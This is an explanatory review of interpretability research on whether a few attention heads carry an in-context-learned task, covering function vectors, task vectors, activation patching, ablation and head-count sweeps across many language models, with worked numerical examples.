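# How many attention heads carry a task learned in context?

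## What does it mean to say that a few attention heads hold the task?

In-context learning is a language model's ability to perform a task it infers from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights (the numbers set during training). Given the prompt "big → small, hot → cold, tall →", a capable model will usually continue with "short", even though the prompt never mentions opposites. Atkinson and Harsha's course notes, *In-context Learning* (2024), date the modern study of this ability to the 2020 paper on GPT-3, a model that did well on a wide range of language benchmarks without any task-specific training.

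The model has to pass something equivalent to "give the opposite" from the two pairs to the word "short". One influential hypothesis is that a handful of attention heads, out of the hundreds or thousands in a model, carry this information. To understand the hypothesis, it helps to know what a head is and how researchers interfere with one.

### Heads and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for every token position. The vector starts out as an encoding of the token itself, and each layer of the model adds something to it. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Two kinds of component add to it: attention heads, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on one position at a time. At the last token of the prompt,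 as Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, write it, the update is

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_{j \le J} a_{\ell j}$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the state after layer $\ell$, $m_\ell$ is the output of that layer's MLP, and $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of head $j$ of the layer's $J$ heads. GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model common in this literature, has 28 layers of 16 heads, so the sum includes 448 head outputs. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 has 80 layers of 64 heads, so its sum includes 5,120.

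Because the update is a sum, an experimenter can remove or replace one head's term without changing the others in that layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) bases its analysis on the fact that the heads of a layer run in parallel and each adds its own result to the stream. Changing one head can still affect heads in later layers, because their input includes its output.

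Each head first computes a value vector from the stream at every position, $v_i = W_V x_i$. It then mixes those vectors according to an attention pattern, $r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$, where $A_{ij}$ is the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$. Finally, it projects the mixture back into the stream as $W_O r_i$. This moves information from one token to another. In the antonym prompt, information about the task must reach the last position from the earlier pairs, because neither "tall" nor the final arrow indicates that the task is to give opposites. An MLP cannot move this information, because it operates on a single position. For this reason, Todd and colleagues searched only attention heads.

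A single head may not be the natural unit to count. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits a model's attention weights into smaller functional parts, none of which is confined to a single head. The paper treats this as suggestive, indirect evidence that computations run across heads. If they do, counting heads may partly mean counting fragments of one mechanism.

### Patching, ablation and steering

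Observing a head's output can show that it varies with the task. To learn whether the output affects the model's answer, researchers change the output and check whether the answer changes.

Activation patching replaces an internal activation in one run of the model with the activation from another run. For example, shuffling the answers in an antonym prompt gives "big → cold, hot → small, tall →", which no longer shows the task, so the probability of "short" falls. If copying a single head's output from the run on the intact prompt into the run on the shuffled one raises that probability again, the output was sufficient, in this setting, to restore the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call this direction denoising. The reverse, noising, copies an output from the shuffled run into the intact one and tests whether the correct output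 was necessary for the answer. They stress that the two directions are not symmetric and can identify different components.

Ablation, a blunter method, removes a head's contribution by setting its output to zero or to its average over a dataset. Many researchers prefer the average, because zero has no special meaning in the model and may push it into a state that ordinary text never produces.

A steering vector is a vector that an experimenter puts into the model's internal state at inference time to change its behaviour. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, give a general form:

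$$h_\ell \leftarrow \alpha h_\ell + \lambda v$$

The vector $v$ is added to the existing state when $\alpha = 1$ and replaces it when $\alpha = 0$, while $\lambda$ sets the vector's strength. Suppose $v$ comes from runs on antonym prompts, and the model now gets only "tall →". If the model answers "short" with $v$ but not without it, the vector has replaced the examples. However, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that vectors with a positive effect overall often have no effect, or the opposite effect, on particular inputs.

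### From induction heads to function vectors

The first heads that researchers linked to in-context learning were induction heads, which Elhage and colleagues found in two-layer models with no MLPs. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines them by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. An induction head attends to the token that came after an earlier occurrence of the current one (prefix matching), and it raises the probability of that token as the next output (copying). Given A B … A, it raises the probability of B. In small models this takes two heads. One in an earlier layer marks each position with the token before it, and the induction head uses those marks to find the position to attend to.

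Taken literally, this rule gives the wrong answer in the running example. The tokens after the earlier arrows are "small" and "cold", so an induction head would promote those two words at the last arrow. It could not copy "short", which does not appear in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues therefore proposed more broadly that similar circuits perform a fuzzy match, in which the earlier pair need only resemble the present one, and that such circuits account for most in-context learning in large models. They studied 34 transformers over the course of training and ran more than 50,000 head ablations. They rated their evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models but only correlational for large ones.

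A later paper, *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), reports such a test with a control. On synthetic token sequences, zeroing all the induction heads dropped models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance, while zeroing an equal number of randomly chosen other heads had little or no effect. Without that comparison, the drop might only show that a damaged model performs badly. However, a model can predict these sequences by looking back for repeats, which induction heads are good at, and finding the opposite of a new word takes more than that.

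Olsson and colleagues also measured in-context learning differently, as how much lower the model's prediction error is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. This measure is not tied to any particular task. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, found that it can diverge from accuracy on tasks with examples, and that different heads drive the two. They compared the top 2 per cent of induction heads with the top 2 per cent of function-vector heads, those whose outputs best restore the right answer on shuffled-label prompts. In seven of their twelve models, the two groups shared no heads.

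Todd and colleagues identified function-vector heads by patching every attention head in GPT-J in turn. A few heads, mostly in the early-middle layers, had the strongest effects. These heads attend mainly to the example answers, "small" and "cold" in the running case. Todd and colleagues hypothesized that these heads transport the information that identifies the task, and they summed the heads' average outputs on a task into one steering vector, the function vector.

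Da Silva and colleagues use the term "localization hypothesis" for the claim that a small set of attention heads carries the information about which task the examples demonstrate. They credit it to Olsson and colleagues, who made a claim in 2022 about one type of head but did not say how few heads would be enough. The idea that a "handful" of heads serves many tasks appears in Todd and colleagues. After testing function vectors on a much wider range of models, Da Silva and colleagues concluded that the hypothesis does not always hold. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) still takes it as a starting point and offers another way to rank the heads.

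In the same year, Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used a similar method on the whole residual stream instead of individual heads. In the running example, they would give the model "big → small, hot → cold, plum →", where "plum" is a dummy query that keeps the real question out of the vector. They would save the state at the last arrow after some middle layer and call it the task vector. They would then run the model on "tall →" alone and replace the arrow's state at the same layer with the saved one. (The term "task vector" was already in use for a direction in the space of a model's weights that corresponds to a task. The motivation is similar, but the vector here is made of activations.) Across 18 tasks and seven models, the procedure kept around 80 to 90 per cent of normal in-context accuracy, while the models without examples or vector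 reached 10 to 20 per cent. The vector could also override the examples in a prompt. When the prompt demonstrated the past tense but the task vector was for the "-ing" form, the model produced the "-ing" form 95 per cent of the time.

*Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) turns this into a criterion: a model has formed a task vector if the vector brings performance close to that of the full prompt and above that of no examples. By this standard, many models compress the task into one vector at one position. But the state that Hendel and colleagues saved is the sum of what every head and MLP had written there up to that layer. The vector's success is evidence that the task information is compact by the time it reaches the last arrow, but it doesn't show how many heads put it there. How the vector forms is still "poorly understood", according to *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context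 Learning* (2025).

### Four claims inside "localized"

The claim that a few heads hold the task can mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

| Claim | In the antonym example | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | The outputs of a few heads, put into a run on "tall →", produce "short" | No small set of heads has this effect |
| Necessity | Without those heads, the model fails on the full prompt | It still answers "short" after their removal |
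| Sharing | The same heads carry the task when the examples show capitals or past tenses | Each task depends on heads of its own |
| Exclusivity | The remaining heads carry no information that the task is opposites | A vector made only from the remaining heads also produces "short" |

A working function vector supports the claim that the heads are sufficient for the task, but it doesn't show that they are necessary. Suppose a model has two heads, A and B, that each write the same vector $u$ at the last arrow whenever the examples show opposites, and its later layers output an opposite if at least one copy of $u$ is present. Patching A's output into the run on the shuffled prompt restores "short", so A is sufficient. Removing A from the run on the intact prompt leaves B's copy of $u$, and the model still outputs "short", so A is not necessary. A is not exclusive either, since B carries the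 same information. An experimenter who ablated the heads one at a time would conclude that neither matters, because the output changes only when both are removed.

This is a logical OR gate. Heimersheim and Nanda compare it with an AND gate, where the later layers need different contributions from heads A and B. With an AND gate, removing either head breaks the answer, so both are necessary, but patching only one restores nothing, so neither is sufficient alone.

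Real models contain something like the OR gate. Heimersheim and Nanda describe how, in sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", certain heads copy the right name to the output. When researchers ablate those heads, backup heads that had not been copying the name start to do so. They replace only part of the lost contribution, about 70 per cent in one measurement, so the ablation still shows an effect, but one much smaller than the original heads' contribution. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) also cites early studies that found a simpler kind of redundancy, in which a subset of a model's heads was enough for strong performance.

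Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that researchers often slide from one claim to another. They annotated 186 claims in 50 papers on the internals of models and judged that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supports. Patching finds what they call a control handle, a place where intervention changes the output, but it doesn't show whether the model needs that place or has others like it. They are also stricter about necessity than most experimenters. To say that the model would have failed on a particular prompt without head A, an experimenter has to specify what stays fixed when A is removed. This matters because a backup head changes its behaviour when A is missing, unlike B in the toy model, which was writing $u$ all along. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend running both noising and denoising,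 which Joshi and colleagues regard as a practical step towards closing the gap between claims and evidence. That seems about right, since running both would catch the two-head case provided the experimenter thought to remove A and B together.

### Why the answer matters

If a few heads hold the task, researchers have far less of the model to study. In Llama 2 70B, they could study the 100 heads that Todd and colleagues used instead of all 5,120. How much this helps depends on which of the four claims is true. Steering requires only sufficiency, though sharing is convenient because one list of heads then works for every task. A monitor that reads off which task a model is performing needs necessity, because if the model can find opposites without the watched heads, their outputs may give no sign that it is doing so. Explaining the behaviour while ignoring the remaining heads also requires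 exclusivity, which is the hardest to establish because it is a claim about thousands of components at once.

Todd and colleagues hoped their work would make models easier to audit and control, but warned that the same knowledge could help someone inject a harmful function into a model or strengthen one already there. Knowing which heads are sufficient for the function would be enough to do this, even if those heads weren't necessary for it.

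## How is a function vector built, and why were ten heads thought enough?

Todd and colleagues first tested a vector that did not require choosing heads. They ran GPT-J on a set of antonym prompts, averaged the state at the last token, and added that average to the state at layer 12 while the model read one new word with no examples. GPT-J then produced the word's opposite 24.3 per cent of the time. The average state therefore contains something about the task, but also everything else the model writes at that position. A function vector instead uses the outputs of only a few heads.

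### The recipe

Suppose the task $t$ is to give opposites. The experimenter collects a set $P_t$ of 100 prompts that the model answers correctly, each with ten correct pairs followed by a new query word. For head $j$ of layer $\ell$, the experimenter records the output at the last token of every prompt and takes the average:

$$\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j} = \frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p \in P_t} a_{\ell j}(p)$$

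Averaging removes most of what is specific to one prompt, such as the query word, and keeps what the prompts share. That includes the task, but also the layout, since every prompt uses the same question-and-answer template.

Then each head gets a test of its own. The experimenter runs the model on a shuffled-label prompt $\tilde p$, whose mismatched pairs no longer show the task, and replaces one head's output with its average from the intact prompts. The indirect effect is the resulting rise in the probability of the correct answer $y$:

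$$\mathrm{IE}_{\ell j}(\tilde p) = f(\tilde p \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j})[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

Here $f(\tilde p)[y]$ is the probability that the model gives to $y$ on the shuffled prompt, and the sign $:=$ marks the replacement.

Todd and colleagues used 25 shuffled prompts per task. For GPT-J they used 18 tasks, all of them tasks on which ten examples brought accuracy above that of always guessing the commonest answer. With 448 heads, this comes to 201,600 patched runs. If $\tilde p_{t,k}$ is the $k$-th shuffled prompt for task $t$, averaging over all 450 prompts gives every head one score:

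$$\mathrm{AIE}_{\ell j} = \frac{1}{18 \times 25}\sum_{t=1}^{18}\sum_{k=1}^{25} \mathrm{IE}_{\ell j}(\tilde p_{t,k})$$

The experimenter sorts the heads by this average indirect effect and keeps the top $n$, the set $\mathcal{A}_n$. The number $n$ is the head count. The function vector for task $t$ is the sum of those heads' average outputs on that task:

$$v_t = \sum_{(\ell, j) \in \mathcal{A}_n} \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

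The score averages over tasks, so every task gets the same list of heads. The vector for opposites and the vector for capital cities differ only in the averages that go into the sum.

To use the vector, the experimenter gives the model a prompt such as "tall →" and adds $v_t$ to the state at the last token, at a single layer:

$$h'_\ell = h_\ell + v_t$$

This is the general steering formula with $\alpha = 1$ and $\lambda = 1$. Todd and colleagues found that a layer about a third of the way up the model works well, which is layer 9 in GPT-J and layer 26 in the 80-layer Llama 2 70B.

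The heads in the sum come from different layers, so the recipe adds most of their outputs at a layer other than their own. One of GPT-J's ten heads sits in layer 24, and its output enters the stream 15 layers early. The justification is that all layers write into the same stream, and that earlier work had found that swapping neighbouring layers changes little. That finding is only weak support for moving an output 15 layers. However, when each head's average was added at its own layer instead, GPT-J did about as well on most tasks, worse on translating English into French and better on past tenses.

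### Three heads and two tasks

In this example with invented numbers, a model has three heads and is tested on two tasks, opposites and capital cities, with one shuffled prompt for each. On the shuffled opposites prompt, the model gives "short" a probability of 0.10. On the shuffled capitals prompt, which ends in "France →", it gives "Paris" a probability of 0.20. The experimenter then patches the heads one at a time.

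| Probability of the correct answer (invented) | No patch | Head 1 patched | Head 2 patched | Head 3 patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "short" after "tall →" | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| "Paris" after "France →" | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Average indirect effect | | 0.05 | 0.04 | −0.005 |

Head 1 has indirect effects of 0.06 and 0.04, which average 0.05. Head 2 has indirect effects of 0.01 and 0.07, which average 0.04. Head 3 makes "short" slightly less likely and has no effect on "Paris".

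If the experimenter uses only one head, the vectors for capitals and opposites are both built from head 1, so the vector for capitals lacks head 2, which had the largest effect on that task. With two heads, both vectors include heads 1 and 2, but head 2's output hardly helps with opposites. The experimenter builds the two-head vector for opposites by adding the heads' average outputs over antonym prompts. If these are $(3, 1)$ for head 1 and $(0, 1)$ for head 2, the vector is $(3, 2)$, and the model receives it at the last token of "tall →".

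Using a single ranking for all tasks can make the best head count differ from task to task. A small $n$ is enough when a task relies on heads near the top of the list, but if it relies on a head further down, $n$ must be large enough to include that head, even if that head alone would have been enough.

### Why ten

In GPT-J, the head with the highest average indirect effect scores about 0.053, so patching it alone raises the probability of the right answer by around five percentage points. No single head restores the task, so the vector has to combine several.

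Todd and colleagues chose the number of heads by building function vectors with different head counts and measuring GPT-J's accuracy on 18 tasks with no examples in the prompt. On most tasks, the gains began to level off at around ten heads, but on some, accuracy kept rising as they added more. They used ten heads for every task on GPT-J.

They reported no such sweep for the larger models, and instead scaled the number of heads used roughly in proportion to each model's total.

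| Model | All heads | Heads in the vector | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 448 | 10 | 2.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 1,024 | 20 | 2.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 1,600 | 50 | 3.1% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters) | 2,816 | 50 | 1.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | 5,120 | 100 | 2.0% |

Some increase makes sense, since the strongest head in Llama 2 70B has an average indirect effect of about 0.037, compared with 0.047 in Llama 2 7B and 0.053 in GPT-J. If each head has a slightly smaller effect in a larger model, a vector may need more heads to have the same effect. But the sweep on GPT-J doesn't imply that the share should stay near 2 per cent. A model with hundreds more heads could still use only ten, or it could use a tenth of them. Researchers later ran the sweep on many more models and got results quite different from GPT-J's.

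The number of heads also varies from paper to paper. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* reports 20 for Llama 2 7B and 50 for Llama 2 13B. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2025) uses 100 for each, taken from lists that Todd and colleagues had released. For Llama 2 7B, this raises the share of the model's heads from 2 to almost 10 per cent. The paper also uses 100 for each of three Llama 3 models, whose heads it had to rank anew. The general idea has changed less. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (June 2026) still presents the idea that a small subset of heads transports a representation of the task as the key hypothesis behind function vectors.

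### How well the vectors worked in 2023

The main results cover six tasks: opposites, capitalizing a word, capital cities, English-to-French translation, past tenses and plurals. Todd and colleagues counted the model as correct if its top prediction was the first token of the right answer. They tested the vectors on queries with no examples and on queries that followed ten shuffled examples.

| Accuracy, average of six tasks | No examples | No examples, with vector | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples, with vector |
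|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

These are large effects for a vector built from about 2 per cent of the heads. The results date from 2023 and come from pretrained models that had not been post-trained to follow instructions.

The test included only queries that the model had already answered correctly with ten examples, so accuracy with examples is 100 per cent by construction. GPT-J's 57.5 per cent therefore means that the vector recovered a little over half of what the examples achieved. Later work uses the term "performance recovery" for this ratio of accuracy with the vector and no examples to accuracy with examples. When Todd and colleagues dropped the restriction, GPT-J's accuracy fell only slightly, on a few tasks, so the filter doesn't seem to have inflated the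 results much.

The plateau at ten heads means that an eleventh adds little to the function vector, but on GPT-J the vector's accuracy was still more than 40 points below that of the full prompt. The gap could come from leaving out other heads, from losing details when averaging over prompts, or from adding everything at one layer, which may be too crude. The sweep doesn't distinguish between these explanations, especially since ranking heads one at a time can miss those that matter only in combination.

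GPT-J's baselines suggest another reason for the gap. The model gets 39.1 per cent right on shuffled prompts but only 5.5 per cent with no examples, so the shuffled examples still help. Although their pairs are wrong, they show the layout and the kind of word to answer with. A head that mainly signalled "answer with a capital city" would have a low indirect effect, because the shuffled prompt already provides that information. The ranking may therefore favour heads that carry the information that shuffling destroys, which would fit the vector's near-complete success on shuffled prompts and its weaker results on prompts with no examples.

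Selecting a few heads may remove less interference than Todd and colleagues' results suggest. When they used the average of the whole state in place of the function vector, GPT-J reached only 9.5 per cent on bare queries and 79.5 per cent on shuffled prompts. But Hendel, Geva and Globerson kept most of a model's in-context accuracy with a whole state and no selection. They replaced the state at the last arrow, whereas Todd and colleagues added the average to the state already there, so everything unrelated to the task went in twice. Part of the function vector's advantage may therefore come from how the average was inserted, though the comparison is loose because the two studies used different models and tasks.

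#### Where the vector did little

Results varied widely among the six tasks behind the averages. In one experiment on GPT-J, the vector for capital cities reached 83.2 per cent on queries without examples, while the vector for past tenses reached only 19.7 per cent. Across a wider set of tasks, Todd and colleagues named four on which the vector had little effect: putting a word's first letter in lower case, naming an athlete's sport, giving synonyms, and judging whether a film review is positive or negative. The researchers had left out tasks that GPT-J performed badly with examples, so the model could learn all four from a prompt even though the ten heads' average outputs did not convey them.

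Some of the shortfall comes from how answers are scored. With the English-to-French vector, GPT-J got "wolf" wrong, but the probability of the first token of the correct answer, "loup", still rose by the largest factor of any token. A measure that counts only the top prediction misses this effect.

On 34 further tasks, the average without examples was 46.1 per cent for GPT-J and 74.2 per cent for Llama 2 70B. In many of these tasks, the model must pick something out of its input, such as the first item in a list or the one animal among several objects. The researchers had ranked the heads only on tasks whose answer does not appear in the prompt. The same heads also helped with picking out items, which is some evidence that the list was not tuned to one kind of task.

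The vectors also worked in prompt formats other than the original. Across 20 other templates, GPT-J averaged 40.0 per cent accuracy on queries with no examples when the vector was added, and 6.2 per cent without it. Todd and colleagues then tested ordinary sentences, such as "The word x can be understood as a synonym for". GPT-J completed this one with an antonym 2.4 per cent of the time, but adding the antonym vector raised that to 52.7 per cent, even though the sentence required a synonym.

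### What the ten heads read, and what they write

The ten heads attend mainly to the example answers, as an induction head would, so Todd and colleagues tested all of GPT-J's heads on repeated sequences of random tokens, the usual test for induction heads. Three of the ten had high scores, between 0.31 and 0.56 on a scale where 1 means all the attention goes to the token an induction head would attend to. The other seven attended to the example answers in a task prompt but did not behave like induction heads on random tokens, so the two kinds of head only partly overlap in GPT-J.

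Some evidence partly supports the simple guess that the heads write a list of likely answers. On this guess, a head that receives "small" and "cold" might only make similar words more probable. When the researchers passed the vector for capital cities directly through the model's output step, the top words were "Moscow", "Bangkok", "Paris", "London" and "Madrid". The antonym vector gave words related to reversal, such as "negate" and "counterpart", and the English-to-French vector gave mostly nonsense.

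To test the guess, they built new vectors that produce the same distribution over words as the original but were not otherwise made to resemble it. On opposites, the original vector reached 48.2 per cent, a vector that matched its top 100 words reached 4.8 per cent, and one that matched all 50,000 words in the vocabulary reached 39.6 per cent. On capital cities, the original reached 83.2 per cent, the 100-word match 58.1 per cent and the full match 29.0 per cent. The words a vector favours therefore explain at most part of its effect.

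Opposites also allow a neat argument that the vector cannot work by simple addition. Suppose that a fixed vector $v$ turned any word into its opposite:

$$\text{big} + v = \text{small}, \qquad \text{small} + v = \text{big}$$

Substituting one equation into the other gives $2v = 0$, so $v$ would have to be zero, and "big" and "small" would be the same word. Yet one antonym vector does make the model answer in both directions. The later layers must therefore use the vector together with the query to find the opposite. Consistent with this, the vector loses nearly all its effect when the researchers add it in roughly the last third of the model, where few layers remain to act on it.

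Ten heads could therefore be enough only to specify which task the model should perform. Performing the task, such as finding the opposite of "tall", still requires a large part of the remaining network, including components that never appear in the vector.

### How the examples add up

A function vector averages over 100 prompts, so it gives no indication of how the ten examples in one prompt combine. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, took this up with models from two open families, Gemma 2 and Llama 3. They built a function vector from a single prompt $p$ by summing what the selected heads write at its last token, with no averaging:

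$$v(p) = \sum_{(\ell,j) \in \mathcal{A}_n} a_{\ell j}(p)$$

They then ran the model again with most of the prompt hidden from the last token, which could attend only to example $i$ and the query. The same sum now gives $v_i$, the contribution of one example. In the running prompt, "big → small" has a vector of its own and "hot → cold" has another. The question is whether a weighted sum of these reproduces the vector from the whole prompt:

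$$v(p) \approx \sum_{i} w_i v_i$$

Wang and colleagues fitted one set of weights for a whole batch of prompts, so $w_2$ is the weight of whichever example comes second. On the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the reconstructed vectors had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 with the real ones (1 would mean the same direction) and accounted for at least 87 per cent of the variance. When injected into prompts without examples, the reconstructions recovered most of the real vectors' accuracy. In a smaller test with 20 examples, on two tasks and two models, the fits were somewhat looser, but the reconstructions still had at least 82 per cent of the original vectors' effect.

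A single set of weights that works across prompts is more than the architecture guarantees. A head's output is by definition a weighted sum of what it reads, but the weights come from the attention pattern, which the model computes afresh for every prompt and which could change completely when most of the examples are removed. As a control, the researchers paired each vector with contributions from the wrong prompt, and the similarity was still often 0.80 to 0.85. When they scrambled the directions of the contributions, the similarity fell to almost zero.

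The first control suggests that the examples of a task all write much the same thing, whichever pairs they contain, plus a smaller part that depends on the particular pair. This may be why Todd and colleagues could average over 100 prompts and still get a vector that worked.

Examples don't all count equally, though. With ordinary prompts, the selected heads favour recent examples. Wang and colleagues also wrote ambiguous prompts, in which some examples fit two tasks. For instance, "let → let" fits both "give the past tense" and "repeat the word", while "make → made" fits only the first. They tested prompts with ten examples, three of which were unambiguous. When the model could not pass information between examples, those three received 32 per cent of the attention that went to examples, close to the 30 per cent they would get from an even split. When information could pass from earlier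 examples to later ones, as in normal operation, their share rose to 61 per cent. The fitted weights also shift towards the unambiguous examples. In prompts with five examples, where only the second and fourth were unambiguous, those two had weights of 0.39 and 0.50, and the fifth had a weight of almost zero despite being the most recent.

Reading earlier examples could improve the function vector in two ways, by changing how much attention each example gets or by changing what information the heads take from it. To separate these effects, the researchers combined the attention pattern from one run with the content from another, testing all four combinations. On ambiguous prompts, the change in attention improved the vector's accuracy by at least five points in 146 of 180 combinations of model, task and prompt design. The change in content, without the change in attention, did so in only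 three. The researchers also replaced either the examples or the query while the model computed where to attend. On most ambiguous tasks, replacing the examples hurt the vector far more than replacing the query, but for capitalization, replacing the query hurt it more.

Applied to the GPT-J example, this means that a head attending to "small" and "cold" combines evidence about what the task is, and gives more weight to evidence that rules out a possible task. The analysis explains how information from several examples ends up in one vector, but it starts from heads already selected with the 2023 ranking. Wang and colleagues say that their conclusions depend on that procedure, and that their tasks are simple mappings from one item to another. They treat the number of heads as an empirical choice, using 20 of the 208 heads in the smallest Gemma 2 (nearly 10%) and 70 of the 1,472 in the largest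 (just under 5%). They also tried many layers and strengths for each vector, with strengths of up to 25 or 30 for the Gemma models, and kept the best result. This favours higher accuracies than the 2023 method, which added each vector at one layer without scaling it.

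## What happens when the number of heads is varied across many models?

The plateau at ten heads was measured only in GPT-J. Da Silva and colleagues varied the head count on 36 open models from 14 families, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. On the capital-cities task, two heads were almost enough for GPT-J, while a function vector had no effect on a Mistral model of about the same size until the vector included 128 heads.

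An earlier comparison gave some reason to expect uneven results. Brumley and colleagues (2024), cited by Da Silva and colleagues, found that function vectors worked inconsistently across kinds of task, though the comparison covered only two mid-sized models.

### The models, the tasks and the search

Most of the 36 models belong to families with several versions, such as Llama, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and OLMo. Eleven are post-trained versions of base models that are also in the set.

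The tasks all use word pairs: opposites, past tenses, capital cities, and translation between English and each of French, Spanish, German and Italian. Counting each direction of translation separately gives 11 tasks, but the study's charts cover only nine for each method. The function vector charts leave out Italian, and the task vector charts leave out German. For function vectors, this makes 324 combinations of model and task. Six of the nine tasks are translation, so any overall percentage depends heavily on how well a vector can make a model translate.

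Da Silva and colleagues built each function vector by the 2023 recipe, from prompts with ten examples, and tested it on prompts with none. They varied three settings together:

- the head count $n$, which could be 2, 16, 32, 64, 128, 256, 512 or 1,024
- the strength $\lambda$, which could be 0.5, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64
- the layer that received the vector, which could be any layer of the model.

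For a model with 32 layers, that is up to 8 × 8 × 32 = 2,048 settings per task.

The new study varied the strength, which Todd and colleagues had left at 1, because a sum over a few heads can be short compared with the state it is added to. Such a vector might have little effect even if it points in the right direction. Most models did best within some range of strengths, but the range differed from model to model and, to a lesser extent, from task to task. Some models performed well at a strength of 1, but many others performed better when the strength was changed.

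The same head count means very different things in different models, because the models have anywhere from 208 to 5,120 heads.

| Heads in the vector | Gemma 2 2B (208 heads) | GPT-J (448 heads) | Mistral 7B v0.3 (1,024 heads) | Llama 2 70B (5,120 heads) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.04% |
| 16 | 7.7% | 3.6% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| 64 | 30.8% | 14.3% | 6.3% | 1.3% |
| 128 | 61.5% | 28.6% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
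| 512 | all | all | 50% | 10% |

A vector built from 128 heads uses a small share of the heads in Llama 2 70B, close to the 2 per cent that Todd and colleagues used there, but most of the heads in the smallest Gemma model. The localization hypothesis does not specify whether "a small set of heads" means a small number or a small share. The distinction matters little for GPT-J, where two heads are few by either standard, but it matters a lot for the largest models.

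### How the study measures recovery

As in the 2023 work, an answer counts as correct if the model's most probable next token is the right one. Da Silva and colleagues tested each setting on 50 word pairs and compared the result with the accuracy of the same model when the prompt contained five examples. If $A_0(n,\lambda,\ell)$ is the accuracy with the vector and no examples, and $A_5$ is the accuracy with five examples and no vector, then peak performance recovery is the best ratio anywhere in the search:

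$$R_{\text{peak}} = \max_{n,\,\lambda,\,\ell}\ \frac{A_0(n,\lambda,\ell)}{A_5}$$

They also report an average recovery, which Da Silva and colleagues describe on their conference poster as the mean across layers and the maximum over the other settings. For a model with $L$ layers, this is

$$R_{\text{avg}} = \max_{n,\,\lambda}\ \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\frac{A_0(n,\lambda,\ell)}{A_5}$$

(The formulas printed in the paper divide word by word instead, which cannot be quite right, since the divisor is zero for any word that the model gets wrong with five examples. The paper's text describes dividing by the model's overall five-example performance.)

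To see how the settings interact, suppose a three-layer model gets 80 per cent of the words right with five examples, and an experimenter tries two head counts and two strengths.

| Accuracy with the vector (invented) | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Mean recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 heads, strength 1 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| 2 heads, strength 8 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| 64 heads, strength 1 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
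| 64 heads, strength 8 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

The highest accuracy is 0.64, from two heads at strength 8, so peak recovery is 0.64 / 0.80 = 0.80. Average recovery is 0.62, from 64 heads at strength 1. The two measures give different head counts for the same model and task. At strength 1, two heads reach 0.16 and 64 heads reach 0.60, so an experimenter who tested only that strength would probably have concluded that the task needs many heads. This is the main reason to search the settings jointly, as Da Silva and colleagues did, to find out how many heads a vector needs.

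Recovery can also overstate how well a vector works, because the ratio does not subtract what the model gets right with neither examples nor a vector. If a model scores 30 per cent on the bare prompt and 60 per cent with five examples, a vector that does nothing has a recovery of 50 per cent. This would hardly have mattered in the 2023 results, where the models got very little right on bare prompts, but it could matter for a model that often guesses the task from a single word. The comparison also slightly favours function vectors because the vector is built from ten examples and compared with prompts that have five. Da Silva and colleagues found that ten examples are only marginally better than five on average.

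### How often the vectors worked

Da Silva and colleagues report how many combinations of model and task reached a given level of peak recovery with function vectors under default settings, function vectors after the full search, and the task vectors of Hendel, Geva and Globerson, which don't involve selecting heads.

| Combinations of model and task that reach | 50% of five-example accuracy | 75% | 90% | 100% |
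|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, after search | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

The researchers count 90 per cent of the model's five-example accuracy as full recovery, to allow for noise. By that standard, the default function vector works for one combination in five, and the best one found by the search works for about half. Another 24 per cent of combinations reach between 50 and 90 per cent after the search, and the remaining 24 per cent never reach 50 per cent at any head count, strength or layer.

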